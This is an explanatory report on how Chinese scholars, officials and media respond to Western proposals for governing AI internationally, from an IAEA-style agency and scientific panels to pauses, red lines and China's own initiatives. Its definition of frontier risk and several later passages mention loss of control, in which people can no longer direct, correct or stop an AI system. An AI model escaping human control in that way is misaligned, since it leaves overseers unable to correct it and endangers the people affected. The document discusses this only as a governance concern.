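# How Chinese-language scholarship receives and reframes Western proposals for global AI governance

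## Which proposals are Chinese scholars responding to?

Global AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and agreements that states, companies and international organisations use to manage artificial intelligence across borders. In 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, company founders, officials and academics in North America and Europe began to propose new international bodies to govern AI. Scholars in China have responded with a large Chinese-language literature, much of it in CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), the country's largest database of academic journals and theses, and the rest in think-tank reports and the press. These scholars often accept the problem as Western writers pose it, but discuss it in terms of sovereignty, development and a broader idea of security.

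Chinese scholars also write in the context of their own government's statements, and the government has issued a major one every year since 2023. A scholar who repeats an official phrase may not share the whole official position, so it helps to know which phrases came from the state. Chinese AI scientists are a separate group from both the scholars and the government.

### Frontier AI and frontier risk

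Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer does. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of work, from writing software to answering medical questions, while a narrow system does one job, such as reading X-rays. Frontier risk is the severe harm that frontier models could cause. Writers on the subject usually mean three dangers: the use of a model to help kill large numbers of people, for instance with an engineered virus; the use of a model to mount a large cyberattack; and loss of control (失控, shikong), in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

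Frontier risk in this sense excludes algorithmic bias, lost jobs, surveillance, disinformation and unequal access to AI, all of which raise questions of governance. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from the US think tank the Carnegie Endowment, lists these harms alongside the catastrophic ones. It also notes that policymakers and researchers in the Global North have concentrated on AI's dangers, while discussion in the Global South has focused more on what AI could do for development, a difference that bears directly on the Chinese literature.

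### Seven models for an international body

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review by the Institute for Law and AI, sorts forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions into seven models by function. Sorting by function is useful because bodies with nearly identical names would do very different things.

| Model | What the body would do | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Assess the evidence so that governments share a picture of it | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
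| Political consensus and norms | Give states a forum in which to agree on principles | G7, G20, OECD |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules, or certify that they meet a common standard | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), World Trade Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Inspect, license, restrict or ban | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
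| Stabilisation and emergency response | Warn of incidents and coordinate the reaction | Financial Stability Board |
| Joint research | Pool money, computing power and staff in one project | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Distribution of benefits | Give countries without the technology access to it | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |

The IAEA appears in two rows of the table because it both inspects nuclear facilities and helps states use nuclear technology for peaceful ends. The best-known AI proposals copied the inspection role and offered much less on sharing technology. Some writers kept both roles. According to the review, for example, Stafford and Trager think that a clear leader in AI and the countries far behind it could both gain from a bargain in which the leader shares technology and the others stay out of the race.

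The review focuses on new institutions, so it mostly sets aside how states govern AI without them. The most important example for China is export controls on advanced chips, which the review classes as unilateral regulation because one government makes rules that affect others.

### The nuclear-agency model

The argument began with *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post that three founders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published on 22 May 2023. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence, which most people take to mean AI that matches humans at nearly all mental work. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency) for such projects. The agency would have authority over projects above a threshold, which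 might be a level of capability or an amount of computing power (compute). It could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and limit how widely developers deployed them. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would carry on without licences or audits. The founders hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this workable. Companies would first adopt some of the future agency's requirements voluntarily, and individual countries would then impose them.

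In the post, the founders wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk and to let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say, which in principle made room for states with very different rules on speech. They also suggested a limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year, backed by a new organisation. They rejected an outright halt because they thought it would require something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then.

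The idea reached the UN Security Council in July 2023, when the United Kingdom convened the Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC. The Carnegie paper counts this as support for OpenAI's proposal, but his position was less specific. The IAEA carries out inspections, ICAO sets standards for civil aviation and the IPCC only assesses research, so a government could agree with Guterres and still refuse inspectors. The entity he described would help countries gain from AI, reduce its risks, and run whatever monitoring they had agreed on. Guterres also gave reasons to doubt the nuclear comparison. Powerful models were already available to the public, AI tools could cross borders almost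 without trace, and private companies led the field.

A third version put the United States and China first. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in October 2023. Kissinger and Allison (2023) argued that only these two countries had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models, and therefore shared an interest in restraint, as Washington and Moscow once had over the spread of nuclear weapons. They proposed that President Biden and President Xi talk privately, advised by a group of American and Chinese scientists. Formal negotiations would follow, at first among countries with advanced AI programmes, and would aim for an international framework and an agency comparable to the IAEA.

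Kissinger and Allison rejected more sweeping proposals. Elon Musk had demanded a six-month pause, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to abolish AI altogether, and the psychologist Gary Marcus called for control by a global governmental body. Kissinger and Allison thought all three repeated plans from the nuclear era that had failed because they asked leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. Their example is the 1946 American proposal for a UN authority that alone would possess atomic weapons, which the Soviet representative rejected. But an inspectorate with real powers over American and Chinese laboratories would also limit sovereignty. Kissinger and Allison point to the arms-control treaties that the two superpowers eventually signed, but do not otherwise explain why Washington and Beijing would accept an inspectorate and refuse the more sweeping plans.

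Western specialists soon criticised the nuclear comparison too, and *International AI Institutions* collects their objections. Stewart doubts that inspectors can safeguard AI systems in the way they safeguard nuclear material. Drexel and Depp think states would find such intrusive oversight prohibitively hard to negotiate, even if it worked technically. Sepasspour and Law both note that the IAEA gained strength slowly. It dates from 1957, and the protocol that extended its verification powers came only in 1997. Howard objects that central control over frontier AI would favour the companies already in front. Rejecting the nuclear analogy therefore does not by itself make a Chinese scholar's position distinctively Chinese.

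### Panels, summits and certificates

A scientific panel would require much less of states. The IPCC aims to inform policy without prescribing any, and several Western authors wanted the same for AI. In *The AI Power Paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) called for an independent global body to advise governments on questions as basic as what AI is and what policy problems it poses. Ian Bremmer runs a political-risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was then running an AI company. Kemp and colleagues had earlier outlined a panel that would publish a full assessment every three years and quicker reports on urgent matters. Roberts answers that the IPCC came after almost two decades of multilateral climate assessments, and that scientists agree far less about some AI risks. Companies also hold much of the data that a panel would need.

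Despite these objections, governments have come closer to fully carrying out the panel proposal than any other. The UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In February 2026 Guterres described its aim as making human control "a technical reality", AFP (2026) reported from a summit in New Delhi.

That summit is part of a series that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight nations, including China, agreed there to commission an expert report on the state of the science. Later hosts widened the agenda and replaced "safety" in the title, first with "action" in Paris in 2025 and then with "impact" in New Delhi. The AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and develop testing methods, came out of the early summits. In November 2024 nine countries and the European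 Union, but not China, linked their institutes or nearest equivalents in a network to share methods and results. The network has no treaty and no power over anyone, and in the seven-model scheme it falls somewhere between setting norms and coordinating regulation.

The review also describes a tougher proposal by Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each state would write its own rules and run its own regulator, and the organization would certify that the result met an international standard. Members would put up trade barriers against uncertified countries, and against products with AI from those countries anywhere in their supply chains. The design's main advantage over the nuclear model is that it keeps foreign inspectors away from company secrets. It would affect countries outside the group mainly through lost markets.

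Proposals for a forum differ most in who would be invited. Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted a neutral country to host the organisation, to limit political conflict. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition to promote technology that fits democratic values, counter its misuse by authoritarian regimes, and offer alternatives to digital infrastructure made in China. Chinese writers often complain of the "small circle" (小圈子), a governance group limited to selected, usually Western-aligned, states, and proposals like the Commission's give that complaint some basis.

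### Treaties to limit or pause development

The strictest proposals would restrict the building of advanced AI itself. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants to require developers to get an international agency's approval for deployments and for every new training run (the computation that produces a model) above a certain size. Miotti goes further, proposing a "Multilateral AGI Consortium" that would run the world's only advanced AI facility while a global moratorium barred everyone else from exceeding a compute threshold. Dewey once suggested a similar monopoly but admitted that it might be politically intractable.

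Milder versions ask for red lines, limits that no developer may cross. In 2025 more than 200 people, among them well-known AI scientists and several former national leaders, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks the UN to set binding thresholds. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group discusses it in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists. Support for slowing down has since grown inside the industry. *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, published in September 2026 by China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that several American AI industry leaders had called for a coordinated slowdown because they feared self-improving systems and loss of control.

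None of these plans produced a single world agency, and in March 2024 the Carnegie paper argued that the search for one had faded. It predicted a regime complex (机制复合体) instead, in which several overlapping institutions govern one issue with no single authority above them. Such an arrangement can start without a treaty, and its membership can vary by task. However, it can leave gaps and duplicate work, and a dissatisfied state can choose whichever forum suits it or found a rival one. The paper described such behavior as especially likely between adversaries such as the United States and China.

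### Washington against global governance

"Western" covers conflicting positions. The sharpest conflict is with the government of the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposed letting international bodies create AI governance frameworks, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). When the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every country, the United States "was alone in pushing back", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

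In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios (2026), said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that a focus on speculative risks shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, that safety becomes a pretext for centralised control, and that countries should pursue "AI sovereignty", in practice by adopting American technology. Sovereignty and development are also the two words Beijing uses most against Western proposals.

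President Trump repeated the refusal at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, where he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Shenzhen he also conceded that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). A US State Department official had acknowledged in June that coordination on real-world harms had some value.

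The European Union sometimes sides with the United States. Both objected to a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, which a UN committee approved on 25 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

The date of a Chinese article matters because the US position changed between 2023 and 2026. In late 2023, an author was responding to Western figures who wanted an international agency and to a US president who was sending officials to the Bletchley summit. By 2026, an author could still use the same arguments about sovereignty against Western advocates of an agency, but the White House was making some of those arguments too.

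### The Chinese official line

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, five days after Kissinger and Allison published their article and two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The text (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023) calls for respect for national sovereignty, equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, lasting human control over the technology, and discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern it. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain.

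The next step was the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), issued in July 2024 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. It puts promoting AI development first and safety second, and describes the UN as the "main channel" (主渠道) of governance. In *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024), Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, presents the Declaration as a way to extend and implement the 2023 Initiative.

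China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* on 26 July 2025. Most of the points concern development, including digital infrastructure, data, open-source software and help for poorer countries. In the tenth, on safety, the ministry calls for risk assessment, shared information about threats and emergency response. In the eleventh, it backs the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue.

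Xi spoke in person at the conference on 17 July 2026, when the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was founded in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for laws, monitoring and early-warning systems that would keep AI under human control, and for measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

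The four texts are consistent on most points, but they describe the UN's role differently. The 2024 and 2025 texts call the UN the "main channel", while the official English version of Xi's speech, given on the day China celebrated an organisation of its own, mentions only its "important role". That may be a change of policy or merely the looser drafting of a speech.

The four Chinese documents address nearly all of the seven models, at least in part. They support a scientific panel and a political forum, call for compatible standards and emergency response, mention joint laboratories, and go into most detail on the distribution of benefits. But they lack enforcement at the international level. None proposes international inspectors, a compute threshold, a licence for training runs or a pause. The 2023 Initiative comes closest with its "international institution to govern AI", though the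 ministry left that institution's powers undefined.

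## Who writes this literature, and how do Western ideas reach it?

Officials drafted the four Chinese documents described above, but scholars answer the Western proposals mainly in academic journals, which most readers find through CNKI. Tsinghua University started the database in the 1990s, at first on CD-ROMs covering about 3,500 journals, and a company with ties to the university now runs it. CNKI also holds master's and doctoral theses, conference papers, newspapers, yearbooks, patents and technical standards. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) put its share of the scholarly publications published in China at more than 90 per cent. Because CNKI covers so much, an article's inclusion is almost no evidence of its quality.

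### Reading CNKI inside and outside China

Many Chinese journals release articles on CNKI before the issue is complete, which is called online-first publication (网络首发). Editors may post a manuscript as soon as the peer reviewers and the editor-in-chief have accepted it, even without page numbers. After that, the title, authors and academic content are final, and the editors may correct only small points of wording. The posted version counts as formal publication because the state licenses CNKI's online edition as a separate serial, and the manuscript must already comply with the state's publishing regulations. An online-first article therefore differs from a preprint, which authors post before any review.

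The practice makes some articles hard to date. *人工智能全球治理的现状、困境和中国路径* ("Global AI Governance: Current State, Difficulties and China's Path"; Han, Zhou and Xu, 2025) is in the last 2024 issue of a Guangdong journal but went online on 7 January 2025.

From 1 April 2023, CNKI cut off foreign users' access to several databases, apparently after a directive from the Chinese security services, Times Higher Education reported. CrossAsia, the Asian-studies portal of the Berlin State Library, told its users that the cut affected theses, conference proceedings, the national census and the statistical yearbooks. Foreign users could still access the journals.

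Most of the missing material came back within a year. California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024) announced the return of the statistical yearbooks in mid-March 2024. Theses took longer. East View, which distributes CNKI abroad, reported in its notice *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2024) that foreign subscribers could at that point open dissertations in only three subject groups, as a test. The groups for politics, law and information science, where a thesis on AI governance would normally be classified, remained closed. By April, East View listed both master's and doctoral theses as available again.

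A foreign scholar with access to a subscribing library could therefore read the journal articles throughout. Price is a barrier inside China too. Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had stopped subscribing by 2022 because of the fees, and in December of that year the market regulator fined CNKI's operator 87.6 million yuan (about 12.6 million US dollars) for abusing its dominant position. Readers who don't know Chinese are limited to the journals CNKI translates into English, which it picks by citations and impact factor.

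### The authors

International relations scholars contribute much of the debate about international bodies. Peking University's School of International Studies hosts the *Journal of International Studies* (国际政治研究), which carried two long articles on AI in 2025. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), who both teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi Haotian (2025) of Peking University criticizes scholars for sorting relations between countries into competition or cooperation when the two are usually mixed. Qi classifies these relations by the kind of risk involved, but concedes that risk alone cannot explain them.

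Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) in Shanghai launched a serial in June 2026 with support from the city government. Cai Cuihong, who had earlier presented the Shanghai Declaration as a way to carry out Xi's 2023 Initiative, co-wrote an article on the Global South's strategies in AI governance for the first issue.

Government-linked institutes act as intermediaries between scholars and the state. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), which has ties to the city government, published *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* ("Building International Rules for AI Development"), a report by Lu Chuanying, Tian Li and colleagues (2023), in the same month that Xi announced the Initiative. The report has one chapter on Chinese values in AI governance and another on how China can take part in writing the rules. Li Yan, who wrote the opening article in Fudan's serial, directs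 the technology and cyber security institute of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) in Beijing. Foreign analysts generally place CICIR under the Ministry of State Security. Staff at such institutes publish under their own names and expect officials to read their articles, but the articles do not commit the government to anything.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has published mainly on military AI. In *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("AI's Challenges to International Security and Their Governance"), Zhu Rongsheng, Feng Ziwen and colleagues (2023) review the competing proposals for controlling it. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance has a wider remit. *Shaping AI's Future?*, an English-language study of Chinese policy and debate up to about 2021, lists it among the institutes that emerged to provide "intellectual support"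 for China's part in global AI governance.

Scholars at Marxism schools, which teach the compulsory political courses at Chinese universities, also contribute. In *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* ("The Three Global Initiatives and a New Approach to Global AI Governance"), Zhang Dongdong (2024) of Dalian Maritime University's Marxism school presents Xi's foreign-policy initiatives as an advance on Western thinking.

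Legal scholars began writing about AI early, though often about domestic questions. Han and colleagues cite a 2017 article by Wu Handong, an intellectual property specialist, on how law should regulate AI. Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba later set up a joint programme on AI governance and the international rule of law, according to *Shaping AI's Future?*. Security specialists also work at law universities. Ding Yi, of the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang Tianjiao, of Fudan, warn in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("How AI in US Armaments Affects China–US Strategic Stability", 2025) that the American armed forces' use of AI could set off a nuclear crisis.

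AI scientists are harder to find in the Chinese policy journals. Some of the best known publish their warnings in English, as Andrew Yao of Tsinghua did when he co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme risks. *关于人工智能全球治理的分析* ("An Analysis of the Global Governance of AI"), by Ge Huilin, Xie Guo and colleagues (2025), is a partial exception. Three of its five authors work in the information-science department of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds AI research, and a fourth works at an AI school in Xi'an. But they write more as science administrators than as researchers reporting on their own models.

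Some of the same researchers work across several institutions and publications. Lu Chuanying led the SIIS report, is a guest expert at Tsinghua's security centre, and in 2024 helped a Guangdong journal organise a special section on global AI governance. *策略与力量* ("Strategy and Power"; Zhang Luyao and Lu Chuanying, 2024), a paper in that section, is about technology companies in military AI. Lu wrote it with Zhang, a Fudan doctoral student who had been an intern at SIIS. Feng Shuai, who co-wrote the SIIS report, has articles in both the special section and Fudan's serial. A position that appears in a think-tank report, a journal and a university serial may therefore come from one small circle of colleagues.

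### The genres

Su and Jia's article is an example of an analytical study in this literature, since a reader could judge each step of its argument without caring about Chinese foreign policy. They first compare how nuclear technology and AI are produced, what risks they create and how governments control them. They then use the work of the American psychologist Dedre Gentner to ask what makes a historical analogy sound. For Gentner, a good analogy matches the underlying structure of two cases, not their surface features. Finally, they name two errors that the nuclear comparison can lead to.

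Much of the literature follows another pattern, the "China's approach" (中国方案) article. Han and colleagues, for example, open with a decision of the Communist Party's Central Committee, review the laws of several countries, list four difficulties and then propose "one vision, three principles, four actions". The vision is an equal and inclusive system that benefits all humanity. The principles are equal weight for development and security, inclusive cooperation, and fairness. The actions cover institutions, technology, capacity and ethics.

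Han and colleagues also criticise the genre, saying that most studies of global AI governance expound the meaning of Xi's Initiative and stay abstract, with little on practice. Their own article is more concrete in places. For instance, they propose a fund for projects in developing countries and more votes for those countries in international organisations. They also want China to learn from developed countries' work on AI safety and ethics, which a reader would not expect from the formula about vision and principles.

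Zhang Dongdong follows the pattern more strictly. By 2024 Xi had launched three global initiatives, on development, security and civilisation. Zhang matches each initiative to a "deficit" in AI governance, and each deficit to a Western error: putting one's own development first, seeking absolute security, and believing in a clash of civilisations. Zhang attributes these errors to "Western countries" in general, which makes them hard to test against what any particular Western author proposed.

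Chinese scholars also write digests of foreign debate. Fudan's first issue includes a survey by Lang Ping and Zhang Mengxi of Western think tank publications on AI governance. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) add their own comment to the digest in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Trends and New Developments in Global AI Security Governance"), a Tsinghua centre report on the Dutch government's 2023 summit on military AI. They sort the foreign positions into support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons and a preference for agreed good practice, and then accuse the United States and Europe of using "soft rules" to build their own advantage.

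### Grants and official aims

Chinese journals usually print an author's grant on the first page. Su and Jia had a grant for younger scholars from the National Social Science Fund, which an office under the Party's propaganda department administers. The same fund paid for Zhu and Su Shi's work, and for Zhang and Lu's under a project on "political security risks" in cyberspace. Han and colleagues list four grants, from the National Social Science Fund, the national science foundation, Guangdong province and a research centre in Shenzhen. Zhang Dongdong's grant came from the education ministry, for a project on American strategic narratives and how China should counter them. Shanghai's social science planners funded Ding and Jiang's study of AI in American nuclear forces, and Jiangsu province supported Ge and colleagues.

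These funding notes are better evidence of which questions get studied than of what the studies conclude. Chinese funders pay for studies of American strategy, and those studies unsurprisingly end with advice to China. But the National Social Science Fund supported both Su and Jia's theoretical argument and Han and colleagues' list of principles, so the funder does not determine the kind of article. Governments in Europe and North America also fund social science, and few readers treat a public grant there as evidence of bad faith.

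The state also asks scholars to draw their concepts and theories from Chinese experience and not from Western textbooks. Xi called for such an "independent knowledge system" (自主知识体系) on a visit to Renmin University in Beijing in April 2022. The founders of Fudan's serial have similar aims. In the inaugural message, the university's president, Jin Li, stresses Fudan's record of "serving national strategies" and commits the serial to combining a global vision with "Chinese subjectivity", so that scholars examine world problems on the basis of China's own practice. Jin also asks authors to go beyond tracking policy and making general appeals, and hopes for a Chinese approach that can compete in international debate.

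Scholars were already moving in this direction before 2022. *Shaping AI's Future?* traces the change to the 2008 financial crisis, when Chinese foreign-policy specialists argued over Deng Xiaoping's old advice to keep a low profile and never claim leadership. Even those who defended the advice agreed that China should take on more responsibility. By about 2020, scholars broadly agreed that China should be more active on AI, where few international institutions existed and China could help shape them from the start. Many authors who close with "Chinese solutions" are therefore repeating a position their own discipline had already argued for.

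An official formula is weak evidence of what an author believes, because the author may agree with it or may have included it to get published, and the text reads the same either way. Silence is just as hard to interpret. The authors discussed here criticise Washington and Brussels freely, but none sets out to criticise a Chinese government proposal, and an author who disagreed with one would have good reason not to write about it. An author's stated reasons are easier to judge, because a reader can test them without knowing the author's motive.

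### Eleven texts

The Chinese-language literature is difficult to count, and a recent study by Ge and colleagues does not cover it. They sampled 920 papers on global AI governance from 2016 to 2024, taken from the Web of Science, an international index of mostly English-language journals, and not from the Chinese database CNKI. The annual total rose from 1 in 2016 to 253 in 2024. Using software that maps which papers are cited together, they identified three themes: ethical principles, law and policy, and technical applications.

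The ten papers the study ranks as most important include an online experiment on the moral choices of self-driving cars and surveys of blockchain in smart cities and of digital business strategy. None of the ten is mainly about an international body for AI. The study measures the growth of a mostly English-language field and cannot show how many Chinese scholars favour or oppose any of the Western proposals.

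The table lists eleven Chinese texts, with the Western position that each addresses.

| Authors | Published in | Year | Western position addressed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Feng and colleagues (朱荣生, 冯紫雯) | *Forum on Science and Technology in China* | 2023 | Arms-control lessons for AI; a ban on lethal autonomous weapons | No proposal can dominate in the short term |
| Zhu and Su Shi (朱荣生, 苏适) | Tsinghua security centre report | 2023 | The Dutch summit on military AI | Western "soft rules" serve Western advantage |
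| Lu, Tian and colleagues (鲁传颖, 田丽) | SIIS report | 2023 | International AI rules in general | China should help to write them |
| Zhang and Lu (张璐瑶, 鲁传颖) | *Journal of Strategy and Decision-Making* | 2024 | Companies' role in military AI, chiefly American | States should steer companies towards responsible use |
| Zhang Dongdong (张东冬) | *Russian, East European and Central Asian Studies* | 2024 | The Western outlook in general | Xi's three initiatives surpass it |
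| Han and colleagues (韩永辉) | *Practice and Theory of SEZs* | 2025 | The Bletchley summit; EU and US rules | Some consensus, but fragmented and unrepresentative |
| Su and Jia (苏若林, 贾开) | *Journal of International Studies* | 2025 | The nuclear-agency model | Rejected |
| Qi (祁昊天) | *Journal of International Studies* | 2025 | AI relations as either competition or cooperation | Too simple |
| Ding and Jiang (丁伊, 江天骄) | *Guoji zhanwang* (国际展望) | 2025 | US military AI policy | Destabilising; China should arm itself and promote common rules |
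| Ge and colleagues (葛慧林) | *Bulletin of the National Natural Science Foundation of China* | 2025 | EU regulation; US soft rules | EU rules may not suit developing countries; the US asks too much of partners |
| Li Yan (李艳) | *Global AI Innovative Governance* | 2026 | Summits, risk thresholds and red lines | Supports thresholds; start with "small cooperation" |

Only Su and Jia take the nuclear-agency model as their main subject. Four of the texts concern military AI, which most Western proposals for a frontier-AI agency leave out, and several discuss Western policy in general rather than a particular proposal. Zhu, Feng and colleagues published on the lessons of arms control for AI in March 2023, two months before OpenAI's founders made the comparison famous by calling for something like the IAEA.

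The Chinese texts cited in these sections come from the publicly accessible websites of journals, universities and institutes. They date from 2018 to 2026, most of them from 2024 or later. This selection favours institutions that want foreign or official readers and can afford a good website, which in practice means international relations departments and think tanks in Beijing and Shanghai. It leaves out most theses and many law journals. Official phrases are probably more common in these texts than in the literature since 2018 as a whole, because most of the texts are recent and only authors writing after October 2023 could quote Xi's Initiative. The texts show which arguments Chinese scholars make, but not what most Chinese scholars think.

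### How Western ideas arrive

Many of these authors read English and consult Western texts in the original. Su and Jia's notes include American and British specialists on nuclear strategy, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and a post on the personal blog of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI who wants tight limits on the spread of frontier models. They also draw on Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who argues that a technology's spread through an economy affects the balance of power more than being first to invent it. Su and Jia use his theory to argue against the nuclear analogy, which American authors had done most to popularise.

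"China's approach" articles depend more on Chinese work. Han and colleagues list 31 references, 28 of them in Chinese. The other three concern pricing algorithms, digital capitalism, and the effect of ageing on automation. Han and colleagues take their information about foreign governance largely from two reports named in footnotes, the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* and Stanford University's *AI Index*. From the UN report they take the finding that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

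Chinese papers sometimes misreport Western ideas. Han and colleagues describe the American AI Risk Management Framework as regulation by legislation, but it is voluntary guidance from a standards agency. Su and Jia write that Guterres took up Kissinger and Allison's view when he called for an agency in July 2023, but their own footnote dates Kissinger and Allison's article to October. The mistake makes a UN official's suggestion look like an idea from American strategists.

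Other concepts arrived through joint work. In 2018 Lu Chuanying and an American co-author, John Mallery, published an article in Chinese that applied regime complex theory, which American political scientists had developed for other issues, to AI. Six years later, the Carnegie paper predicted that AI governance would become a regime complex. Lu and Mallery translated "regime" as 体制, while Su and Jia, who cite them, use 机制, so searching CNKI for one term will miss some articles that use the other.

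Ideas pass in both directions at meetings. In April 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the danger AI could pose to human existence. The speakers included two Chinese academics, the Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan and the AI scientist Yi Zeng. Several Chinese sites then carried a commentary on the event that stressed Sanders's idea of a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026).

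The panel is one example in that study, which a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, carried out to see how the Chinese media treat Western writing on AI safety. The researcher collected mainland coverage of four essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years:

- *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, who wants an American "Manhattan Project" for AI
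- *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue that states could deter one another from building such systems
- *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a scenario of a race between the United States and China
- *The Adolescence of Technology* by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic

Of 61 sources, 85 per cent took no position on the argument of the essay they covered. Only 43 per cent mentioned rivalry between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 per cent for coverage of *AI 2027* and 18 per cent for coverage of Amodei's essay. *Superintelligence Strategy* drew six articles and *Situational Awareness* thirteen, while *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay drew more than twenty each. Most items had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, but discussions of Amodei's essay on the question-and-answer site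 Zhihu reached nearly 280,000. Technology accounts on the messaging platform WeChat, above all AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), produced the best summaries.

Chinese editors softened what these essays said about China. Wall Street News, a large Chinese financial outlet, published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that names the Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation changed the Party to "large state entities", and AI Era cut every event involving China from its timeline of *AI 2027*. The researcher attributes these changes mainly to individual editors rather than state orders, since the originals are freely accessible in China and some outlets did discuss the rivalry directly. That is a reasonable inference, but editors can remove passages they expect to cause trouble without being ordered to.

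The researcher calls this coverage serious and sympathetic. The 85 per cent figure supports "serious" better than "sympathetic", because a summary that takes no position does not show agreement. The study also covers news sites, WeChat accounts and Zhihu threads rather than scholarship. State-affiliated bodies appear only marginally. The state-owned outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. The four essays are mostly forecasts and strategies, not designs for an international body.

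Readers of the technology media may therefore meet a different version of Western thought from readers of the journals. The media pass on the warnings about superintelligence but often leave out the rivalry between China and the United States. Su and Jia, who work from the English originals, treat that rivalry as part of the problem and accuse Western authors of forcing relations between the two countries into a Cold War framework.

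Some of this material may also reach Chinese regulators. The researcher cites Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, who describes how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers interpret foreign debates and bring them into rulemaking. The media study did not test whether any of the 61 sources influenced rules in this way.

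## Why do some Chinese scholars reject a nuclear-style agency for AI?

Su and Jia object to the nuclear-agency model because they think it rests on a wrong picture of AI. They grant that both technologies have civilian and military uses, could cause a catastrophe, and urgently need governance at a time of great-power rivalry. But they object to concluding from these similarities that the same kind of control would work for AI.

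### The argument

Su and Jia begin with a theory in international relations that power shifts towards the country that first masters a "leading technology" (领先技术), as Britain did with steam-powered textiles and Germany with chemicals. People who accept this theory tend to class AI with nuclear technology. Su and Jia, following Jeffrey Ding, reply that how widely a technology spreads also matters. Electrification took fifty years to raise productivity across the economy, so a country gains little from a technology that few people use.

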